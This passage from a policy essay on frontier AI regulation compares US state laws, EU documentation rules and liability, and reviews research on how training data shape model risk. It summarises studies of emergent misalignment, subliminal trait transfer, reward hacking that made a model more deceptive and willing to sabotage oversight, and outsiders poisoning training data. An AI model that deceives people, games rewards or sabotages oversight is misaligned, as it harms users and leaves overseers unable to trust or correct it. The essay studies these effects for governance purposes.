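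Answers on request would suit both the writer and the nurse without requiring a public index. Larkfield could tell the writer that it copied 350 pages from her site, and when, so she would know whether it had ignored her opt-out. It could check the nurse's identity before searching for his posts. Both would still have to trust Larkfield to search honestly. The simplest improvement to the EU rules would be to make the Commission's voluntary recommendation compulsory and extend it from whole domains to individual pages and the dates of copying.

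## The case for regulating uses, developers or harm instead of models

A complete index of training data would help the travel writer, but it would not protect a patient whose hospital used the model carelessly. Some critics therefore think lawmakers are wrong to attach duties to models. They disagree about whether to regulate the uses of AI, the companies that develop it, or the harm it causes instead.

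### Rules for the hospital and the bank

Suppose a hospital uses a general-purpose model to summarise 100,000 patient records a year, and one summary in 500 leaves out something important, such as an allergy. If nurses check every summary and catch 95% of these 200 dangerous omissions, ten get through. At another hospital that uses the same model without checks, all 200 get through. A book club could use the model with the same error rate without anyone being hurt.

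The hospital, not the model's provider, controls these differences, and it already answers to health regulators who know why a missed allergy matters. A bank that used the same model to decide on loans would answer to financial regulators, who know what unfair lending looks like. Koonin (2026), a fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, considers regulating domestic applications "already underway and broadly feasible", but thinks traditional regulation works much less well on frontier development, partly because compliance is hard to verify.

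In November 2023, as the EU negotiated the final text of the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy tried to build the law on this principle. They circulated a paper opposing "un-tested norms" for foundation models, an older name for general-purpose models. "The inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems", they wrote, according to TechInformed. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023) reported that they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", initially without sanctions. European developers such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha had pressed for lighter rules.

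The three governments lost most of that argument, since the final Act has binding duties and fines for model providers. But even their paper would have made developers write model cards, so they accepted that someone had to describe the model and that the hospital could not.

That is also the main objection to use-based rules. If an update raises the model's omission rate to one in 100, the hospital gets 1,000 dangerous summaries and its nurses miss 50. The hospital can complain or stop using the model, but it can't find or fix the cause. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, make the same point about more serious flaws. A tendency to deceive people would arise during training, and users could do little to detect it. They find it especially odd to rely on rules for users when the model might blackmail or defraud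 those users.

Rules on how AI is used also depend on users obeying them. A hospital will fill in an impact assessment, but someone trying to make a biological weapon won't.

These rules may also be expensive to follow. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI used in decisions that could materially affect access to jobs, loans, healthcare and other services. The requirements covered developers, distributors and businesses using the AI, though small businesses using it were exempt. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that a company advertising a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. A narrower law could avoid that result, but it would still apply to many more organisations than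 a law for the handful of companies at the frontier.

Use-based rules seem to work best for common errors that a hospital or bank can measure and catch, but they are much weaker against rare, severe failures that begin in training.

### Rules for the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan write that "there is no such thing as a safe model per se," and would instead regulate the large companies that develop frontier AI. They describe the corporation as "a far older and more stable structure" than a model, and compare AI developers to banks. Drug regulators can approve one product at a time because a pill rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but regulators supervise the bank itself because its products can become risky overnight if its processes fail. An AI service is more like a bank's product, because its safety depends on continuous monitoring and defences against new attacks.

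One argument against regulating models is that nobody has found a good way to decide which ones to cover. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding. It almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which was the threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that month. A law could instead cover any model with dangerous capabilities, but that would give developers a reason not to look for those capabilities.

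Other risks do not belong to any one model. A spy might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer with two models, a very capable agent with no knowledge of non-public data on biological threats and a much weaker model that has that knowledge. Separate assessments might find both acceptable, even though the two together could be dangerous. A regulator would therefore need documentation of what went into both models, and would need to know whether they could work together.

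Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Such a company might report at regular intervals on new capabilities and precautions in all its models, and report major decisions in between. Lawyers would then not have to decide when an updated model becomes a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the duties should be, from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants undergo.

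Companies could try to divide their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and that so few firms are at the frontier that such a split would be obvious.

They have more trouble with dangerous models from small companies. A start-up that spent $20 million imitating a frontier model would have no obligations under their sample law, even if its model could help someone make a weapon. They concede that they "do not have any very good answer" to the risks from models behind the frontier. Their proposal would still cover the most advanced systems, but the start-up's model might be the one a criminal could download.

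Defenders of model thresholds also point to their simplicity. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* argues that training compute is fairly easy to define, measure and verify. A spending threshold is harder to define because it is unclear, for example, whether the cost of a data centre counts as AI research spending if half its chips serve customers.

### What California, New York and Illinois require

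Three states have passed laws close to this design. California's SB 53 came first, followed by New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315. Their fullest duties apply to "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained or started training a frontier model and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

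| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Compute that makes a model "frontier" | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
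| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risk, responds to dangerous results, protects model parameters from theft, and manages risks from using models internally. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the definition of catastrophic risk, which covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must contribute to the incident by giving expert help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

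SB 53 requires the company to follow its own framework, and California's attorney general can sue if it doesn't. With each new frontier model, the company must publish a transparency report that includes a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months. The law protects employees whose job is to manage these risks when they report serious dangers.

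New York's law is very similar to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two frameworks identical, although New York's adds the words "in detail" to the requirement that companies describe how they handle each subject. The main differences are in supervision. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules. Large developers will pay for the office and file a statement with it every two years.

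New York also weakened the act before it took effect. The original version allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets lower fines and gives private individuals no right to sue over violations.

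Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois is the third state with such a law and the first to require independent audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an engrossed bill that preceded the final act, the auditor would see unredacted documents, could not have a financial interest in the developer, and could not accept a fee that depended on the result. The developer would publish the audit report within 30 days, with redactions. Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirm that the signed law kept the 2028 start date for audits.

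These laws only partly follow the Carnegie proposal. They depend partly on a company's size and regulate its practices, but most of the duties still concern models above a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 fell below this threshold, so they would not count as frontier models in any of the three states, even though Anthropic itself is easily large enough. A $1 billion spending test would have avoided this gap.

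The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. California and New York require a company to report the theft of a frontier model's parameters only if it results in death or injury. The engrossed Illinois bill has the same wording. Under these provisions, a company would not have to tell the state that a foreign government had stolen its most dangerous model until someone was hurt. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

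None of the states' lists of what frameworks and transparency reports must contain mentions training data. A company could describe data filtering as one of its safeguards, but it does not have to. In New York, a privately held developer's filing must name anyone who owns at least 5% of the company, but it need not name any datasets. California deals with training data in AB 2013, which the official digest of SB 53, available from CalMatters, describes as existing law. A regulator who wanted to know whether two of a company's models were both trained on virology papers would have to ask the company or look elsewhere.

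Advocates of stricter rules object that companies write the standards they have to meet. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. It argues that all three leading developers have retreated from or worked around their own commitments in the past two years. Illinois's auditors could catch a company breaking its commitments, but a company with weak commitments could still pass the audit.

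New York's fines are also small. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion, which is 500 times New York's maximum of $3 million for one violation. Bad publicity may worry such a company more than New York's fine.

### Making companies pay for harm

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company. Suppose a safeguard would cost Larkfield €2 million and cut the chance of a €1 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. If Larkfield has to pay for accidents, the safeguard saves €5 million in expected damages, so the company has a good reason to buy it. Regulators don't need to know about the safeguard, and nobody has to fill in a form before release. The company also can't avoid liability by following an outdated checklist.

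The EU is about to extend this kind of liability to software. The revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it will cover products that reach the market after that date. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

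That can still be very hard to prove about an AI model. Suppose a company sells an app, built on Larkfield-1, that advises diabetics on insulin. A customer follows its advice and spends a week in hospital. Her claim could go like this:

1. She gives the court enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the app's message and her medical records.
2. The court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
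3. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
4. If the case is still excessively difficult to prove, for instance because the technology is so complex, she may only need to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The court then presumes it.
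5. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

She could sue the app company and probably Larkfield too, because the directive also covers makers of defective components. A missing training-data summary would probably not trigger the presumption in step 3, since the summary exists mainly to help people enforce their rights rather than to prevent injuries. A missing risk assessment might help her more, if the court accepted that the duty to write one was a product-safety rule.

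Her case depends on what the companies wrote down. Larkfield's records might show that the model learned dosing from withdrawn medical leaflets, or that its staff had removed those leaflets and tested the result. But a court can order a company to disclose only evidence that the company has. A developer that never recorded its sources could argue that it had nothing to disclose, so the presumption against companies that refuse disclosure might not apply. Without a duty to keep records, careful developers could give claimants more evidence than careless ones. Liability may reduce the need for officials to read documents before release, but it makes it more important for developers to keep them.

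The directive also leaves out many of the harms in dispute. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. A job applicant wrongly rejected by a CV-sorting tool could not claim under it, and neither could an author whose book Larkfield copied. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make other claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

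The basic objection to liability is that compensation comes only after people are hurt. Lawmakers can accept that for an injury that takes a week in hospital, but hardly for a pandemic. Liability also deters less when the damage exceeds what the company owns. Suppose a developer with €200 million in assets faces a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing €5 billion of harm. The expected harm is €5 million, but the developer can lose only its assets, so its own expected loss is €200,000. It would not spend €1 million to remove the risk, even though doing so would leave society €4 million better off on average.

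Compulsory insurance would help up to the amount that insurers were willing to cover. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed going further by awarding punitive damages in smaller cases where the company had also risked a disaster too large to compensate. Courts could then act before such a disaster happened, but they would need good records of the company's tests and decisions to estimate how likely it had been.

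*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting developers from tort claims over customers' misuse if they volunteer for certification by private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. This could persuade companies to accept outside scrutiny without a legal mandate. The protection would be dangerous if certifiers competed for business by being lenient, because victims would lose their claims and the public would have only the certificate to rely on.

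### The US federal position

Congress has not settled on any of these designs, and the White House has mostly tried to limit what states do. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. According to IAPP, it relies on lawsuits by the Justice Department and cuts to states' federal broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so New York and Illinois went ahead with their own laws. Overriding state laws, which lawyers call pre-emption, would normally take an act of Congress.

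Two drafts from 2026 would override state AI laws. The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed one in June, with an override lasting three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that it would freeze state laws on AI development and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Kelley (2026) explains in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that it would also write existing federal programmes into law. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group said it did too little about advanced AI.

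In September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A duty of care would come closer to the adequacy standard that ARI wants, because a company could breach it even if it followed its own framework fully. Congress had passed neither proposal by early December 2026.

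The administration has preferred voluntary arrangements. On 29 September, Trump announced that he and the leaders of AI companies had signed an accord on internal and external reviews, and praised their "tremendous self-policing". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*, reported that details were not immediately available. According to an article on the legal site Lawfare, officials are considering a more formal version, a self-regulatory body whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer.

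The government may already be stricter in practice than this sounds. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* claims that the administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". If so, some American developers face something like the approval process for medicines, but without published tests or a clear right of appeal.

Trump's latest remarks leave it unclear whether he opposes robust AI regulation in general or only international rules. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) covered his speech to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November as a warning against "robust regulations". But Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for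 safety cooperation* (2026) also presents the speech as a rejection of global rules. If he opposes only international regulation, he could still sign the Senate's bill. But he also said he opposed "anything to control and stifle" the technology, and a duty of care and a power to block models might well do that.

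## How much training data reveal about a model's risks

Documenting training data can make a model safer only if someone who knows the data can predict or change what the model will do. Researchers have tested this by training otherwise identical models on different data. They found that the data strongly affects what dangerous knowledge a model has, but affects its conduct much less predictably. Even where the link is strong, the relevant fact may be missing from both the EU's public summary and the confidential documentation, so that only someone with access to the data could find it.

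### Abuse images in LAION-5B

In December 2023, Stanford University researchers reported on LAION-5B, a free index of links to more than five billion captioned images, which developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* describes hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in the dataset. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*, the researchers counted 3,226 suspected instances, and outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) warned that a small number of such images may be enough to create many realistic new ones.

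LAION, the German non-profit that made the index, had filtered for this material before release but missed some of it. It withdrew the dataset and, in August 2024, published a version with 2,236 links removed, according to The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images*. Removing the links did not change models that developers had already trained on the original dataset.

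A Stanford team found that fewer than one in a million links in the LAION-5B dataset led to suspected child sexual abuse images. The team could find them because the dataset was open to inspection. Under today's EU rules, a company that trained mainly on LAION-5B would have to name it and describe in general terms how it removed illegal content. Officials could ask for a longer account of the filters. These disclosures could all be accurate without leading anyone to suspect that the images were there.

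The dataset's name was still useful after the Stanford report came out. People could tell that Stable Diffusion was affected because its developers had disclosed the dataset, but they could not tell whether image generators whose developers kept their data secret were affected too.

### Removing dangerous biology before training

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that training data control what a model knows. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with text relevant to biological weapons and some without it. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms such as "pathogen", which was about 8% of the pre-training documents. A milder filter used a second program to keep harmless biology documents in the last part of training. Filtering took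 less than 1% of the computation used to train a model.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. On the harder of two tests of hazardous biology, they did no better than guessing.

The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge, as a criminal might with a downloaded model, by fine-tuning them on 24,453 biology documents for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The models still substantially resisted learning it. Safeguards that developers add after pre-training usually fail within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, because they only suppress dangerous facts the model has already learned.

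The filtered models could still answer correctly if the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A second safeguard, which disrupts how a model processes text on dangerous biology, mostly prevented this. No combination of defences that the team tried stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, found a smaller effect at Anthropic. They filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and trained pairs of models whose size they did not publish. Filtering lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about these weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points above chance, or a third.

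Chen and colleagues' comparison of filters shows that a model's documentation can be misleading about its risks. They scored several classifiers on sample documents, and the most accurate was a prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 0.96 out of 1. A smaller fine-tuned classifier scored 0.94. But when they added the prompted classifier to the smaller one as a second check, the resulting model had slightly more knowledge of weapons than a model trained without filtering. They suspect that the sample documents, which an AI had written, did not resemble real web pages. A regulator who saw only the classifiers' scores would probably have preferred the combined filter, even though it did not reduce the model's knowledge of weapons.

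Training data filters may improve. *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, by researchers at Anthropic and Stanford, tested removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, this slowed the learning of medicine as much as cutting training compute 7,000-fold would have.

The EU template does not cover such filters, so the public might never learn that a provider had used one. An official would probably learn this from the provider's confidential account of how it cleaned its data. Neither could tell how well the filter worked without testing the model.

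### Narrow data and broad misbehaviour

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts because a model can learn them only from a small set of documents. They do not expect it to work as well for tendencies, such as being abusive or agreeing to harmful requests, which a model can pick up without specialised knowledge. Earlier researchers found that removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate.

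Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Researchers first reported it in early 2025, after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), using sets of 6,000 wrong answers on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

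Later work extended the finding to other models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

A set of 6,000 answers of 500 tokens each contains 3 million tokens. If Larkfield fine-tuned its model on this set, it would make up one in every 4 million tokens of the model's training text, and Larkfield would not have to name it. The same answers would probably have little effect if they were scattered through pre-training. A reader therefore needs to know both what the data contained and when the provider used them, but the EU summary does not give the order in which data were used.

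Even someone with full access to the training data might miss the problem. In the OpenAI experiments, subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misbehaviour than absurd ones, and it takes a doctor or a mechanic to spot them. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also trained models, mainly Qwen models with 32 billion parameters, on answers that people had written to chemistry questions on the question-and-answer site StackOverflow. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the most popular ones also caused some, and few inspectors would object to a dataset of popular chemistry answers.

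The task a model learns from its training data may also reveal more about its risks than the subject of the data. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, made twelve sets of bad answers by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advising, tutoring, criticising and summarising). They tested models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Misbehaviour usually spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts on the same subject. A model trained to tutor badly in medicine would therefore be a bigger worry as a finance tutor than as a summariser of medical papers. The EU template covers types of content, but not what the provider trained the model to do with them.

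Testing is a much easier way to find this kind of misalignment. Wang and colleagues used 44 questions, and largely reversed the damage with 120 correct examples. But ordinary tests missed the early signs. When the team mixed good and bad answers in the training data, misbehaviour appeared only once bad answers reached 25% of the health data or 75% of the code. A pattern of activity inside the model that the researchers associate with a "toxic persona" had already increased at 5%, so someone monitoring it could have noticed a problem while the model's answers still looked fine.

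Malicious outsiders can also change a model's behaviour by planting a much smaller share of bad documents in its training data, and a summary of the data's sources and sizes would not reveal them.

### What models learn from writing about AI

Pre-training data contain much writing about AI, from science fiction to research on how models might deceive people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this writing affects how models behave. They trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. They used ordinary data for one and removed most of the text about AI for another. For the other two, they added AI-written documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

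Each model then answered 4,174 questions by choosing between two actions, such as making its successor loyal to its developers or to itself. The team had written the extra documents about situations in 2,671 of the questions, and used the rest to test whether the effect extended to situations the documents didn't cover.

| Training data | Bad choices, situations in the added documents | Bad choices, other situations |
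| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The last two models could have identical EU summaries. They were trained on the same public datasets and fall into the same size band, and the team used the same AI models to write both sets of documents. The template covers the names of some of those AI models, but not the plots of the stories. The confidential form has room for a few sentences about synthetic data, so an official might learn of the difference if the provider thought it worth mentioning.

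Even a perfect description could have misled the official about the finished model. All four models went through the same post-training, which included examples of safe behaviour. When they were then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model made bad choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. This supports the idea that pre-training has lasting effects. But the model trained on extra stories about badly behaved AI also behaved better than the ordinary one, the opposite of what anyone would have predicted from the data alone. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct later.

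The models in the experiment chose between two written options, which is very different from acting on a company's computer system. They were also far smaller than frontier models, and the team had the resources for only one training run per dataset. It seems safe to conclude that writing about AI in the training data can affect how a model behaves, but not that anyone can yet predict the effect from a description of the data.

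### Traits that readers cannot see in the data

In subliminal learning, one model passes a trait to another through text that has nothing to do with the trait. Researchers first described it in 2025, using lists of numbers. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tried it with ordinary sentences:

1. They told a "teacher", OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved dolphins.
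2. The teacher rewrote sentences on other subjects, such as how microscopes work.
3. Another AI model discarded rewrites that changed the meaning, and software removed those containing words connected with dolphins.
4. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the "student", on 10,000 of the remaining rewrites.

The student model named dolphins as its favourite animal 19 percentage points more often than a student trained on rewrites from an ordinary teacher. The increase was still 18 points when the sentences insulted dolphins. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested. A fondness for dolphins is harmless, but in earlier work, misaligned behaviour passed from teacher to student through numbers in a similar way.

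If this happened often in commercial training, even full access to the data would be of little use, since an inspector would find only accurate sentences about microscopes. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced the text and testing that model directly. The EU summary could be more useful than the data in this rare case, because providers must name the models on the market that generated their synthetic data.

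Researchers disagree about how often models pass on traits through subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) experimented mainly with Qwen and Gemma models of 7 billion and 4 billion parameters. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small add-on and leaving the model's original parameters unchanged. The trait passed on only with add-ons of certain sizes, and disappeared when the researchers adjusted all the model's parameters. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) also found that subliminal learning was usually absent when they trained the whole model. But they could make it reappear without LoRA by penalising large changes to the model, so the problem is not limited to one technique.

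Askin and colleagues found that a misaligned teacher model can pass on its behaviour just by scoring each token of answers that the student model generates itself. The student became more misaligned this way than by imitating the teacher's answers. This study also used LoRA, so the result may not hold when a company trains all of a model's weights. If it does, the EU template has a gap, because a provider could argue that it doesn't need to name a teacher that generated no data.

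In these experiments, the training method mattered as much as the data. The same rewrites can change one model and leave another unaffected, depending on how the developer adjusts the parameters. Developers describe their training methods in the confidential documentation but not in the public summary.

### Abilities that come from rewards and search

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, which do not yet exist when the provider collects its data. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3-mini ordinary questions and used another model to reward inaccurate answers. The o3-mini model became misaligned, although nobody had shown it a wrong answer to copy. A company could reward accurate answers to the same questions, so someone who inspected only the questions could not tell which kind of answer had been rewarded.

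Officials may be better placed than the public to learn what a model was trained to optimise for. Annex XI of the AI Act, as reproduced by the German consultancy DATUREX, requires providers to explain in their technical documentation what they designed the model to optimise for. The European Parliament and Council added that the detail should suit the model's "size and risk profile", so officials have reason to expect more information about rewards from frontier developers. But a provider can describe only the behaviour it meant to reward. Wang and colleagues trained a model that learned to cheat on real programming tasks. It became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, yet scored zero on their main misalignment test.

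Search tools give a model information after training. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, filtered models did well on 1,000 biology questions when given the relevant abstract. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can give a model a search tool could also search for the information themselves, so the extra danger may be small. The danger could be larger if a capable model combines fifty papers and explains how to use them. The provider's training-data summary does not change when a downstream developer connects the model to the web.

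### What records add to testing

The table compares what different people could have learned in each case.

| Relevant fact | EU public summary | Confidential documentation | Access to the data | Tests of the finished model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abuse images in LAION-5B | Only the dataset's name | The filters, but not what they missed | Yes | Might reveal similar output, but not its source |
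| Removal of dangerous biology | Only if the provider volunteers it | Probably | Yes | Show how much the model still knows |
| 6,000 wrong answers in fine-tuning | No | Only if the provider noticed | Yes, with expert readers | Find the misbehaviour easily |
| Stories about AI | No | Possibly | Yes | Show the effect, but not the cause |
| A trait from a teacher model | Often the teacher's name | Training method, and possibly the teacher | No | Find it only under the right conditions |
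| Rewards for bad answers | No | Possibly | No | Find some of the misbehaviour |

Testing reveals more than training data documentation whenever a harm is common enough to turn up in a reasonable number of attempts and someone has thought to look for it. Testers don't need to know whether a model learned to give dangerous advice from a web page, another model or a badly designed reward. They also measure the combined effect of everything the developer did, which nobody can yet calculate from a list of what went into the model. If a regulator could have only tests or documentation for a frontier model, it should choose tests.

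Tests can mislead in ways that records of training data help to correct. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on a widely used test of hazardous biology, where random guessing would score 25%. They also had to remove questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. A record of the data may also be the simplest way to discover that a developer trained a model on the test itself.

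Testers may also miss what a model has learned if they use the wrong conditions. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model to pick up a fondness for wolves while its instructions described it as ChatGPT. When they tested it with the same instructions, 98% of its answers to questions about its favourite animal mentioned wolves. Without instructions, only 13% did, close to the original model's 9%. If a model had learned something more serious in this way, testers with a record of the training instructions would know which ones to include in their tests.

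Records of training data are also useful when a model passes a test. A model may fail to answer a question about viruses because it never learned the answer or because its developer trained it to refuse. The difference matters most for a model that anyone can download, since a criminal can often undo the refusals cheaply. A tester can try to undo them too, and each attempt on the *Deep Ignorance* models took about 17 hours on two chips. A tester who knew that the developer had filtered the data would still need to make that attempt, but would know which subjects to try and how much effort to spend.

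After a failure, records can show a developer which of its other models used the same faulty dataset.

The most useful records for safety would therefore be a list of what the provider filtered out, with the model's test scores before and after, and a description of the post-training data, rewards and teacher models. Larkfield's list of 200,000 web domains would not have helped anyone predict the result of any experiment described here. Most of the useful records fit better in the confidential documentation than in the public summary, partly because a detailed list of removed biology papers could show someone planning an attack what to read. The public summary helps safety mainly by naming datasets and teacher models, so that outsiders can work out who is affected when one of them turns out to be faulty.

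## What documentation costs developers

Keeping the records that would help safety most would take more work than the EU now requires. Many companies say that even the existing duties cost too much, especially for small firms. The strength of this objection depends on the duty, since filling in a six-page form costs far less than months of risk assessment.

### The objection from industry

A small company fills in much the same form as a large one, so completing it takes a bigger share of its budget. Critics conclude that the rules favour incumbents, which already employ compliance lawyers, and that companies will launch later in Europe or not at all. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made a broader version of this argument in his 2024 report on European competitiveness. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament,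 Draghi was concerned that accumulated rules raise compliance costs and create barriers to entry.

In June 2023, more than 150 executives, including the heads of Renault and Siemens, wrote to Parliament opposing its draft rules for foundation models. According to Fortune (2023), they warned that innovative companies would move abroad and investors would withdraw their money. In July 2025, nearly 50 business leaders asked the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop" covering both general-purpose models and high-risk systems, in a letter published by the EU AI Champions Initiative. Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Robin Rombach of the image-model company Black Forest Labs signed it, but most of the other signatories ran companies better known for using AI than for training large models, such as Airbus and Lufthansa. According to Verdict (2025), more than 30 start-up founders and investors criticised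 the Act in a separate letter.

The Commission refused a general pause, as Agence Europe reported in *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*, and the duties for models began on schedule. But the business leaders' complaint about timing was fair, because when they wrote, the duties were a month away and the Commission had published neither the Code of Practice nor the template for the training-data summary. Mistral still signed the Code once it was published.

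The German AI Association (2026) wrote in March that the way the EU was implementing the Act had imposed "disproportionate burdens" on start-ups and smaller companies.

When the European Commission asked companies what made the Act difficult, they complained more about uncertainty than paperwork. It surveyed 44 companies that had pledged to prepare early, and 75% mentioned ambiguous requirements or a lack of guidance. In a separate consultation of small and medium-sized firms, 30% cited uncertainty about the Act's scope and rules, while 12% cited a lack of resources. Most of these firms were probably thinking about high-risk systems, but a fixed form with instructions at least partly addresses that kind of complaint.

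### Three separate costs

Filling in the public summary is the cheapest duty. If a provider knows where its data came from, this means describing the sources, ticking boxes and having a lawyer check the answers.

Keeping the records behind the summary is a separate job that lasts as long as the provider collects data. A competent developer would do much of this work anyway, because engineers need to know which dataset caused a problem.

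Assessing systemic risk takes specialist staff and outside evaluators, so it is much more expensive, but it applies only to the second tier.

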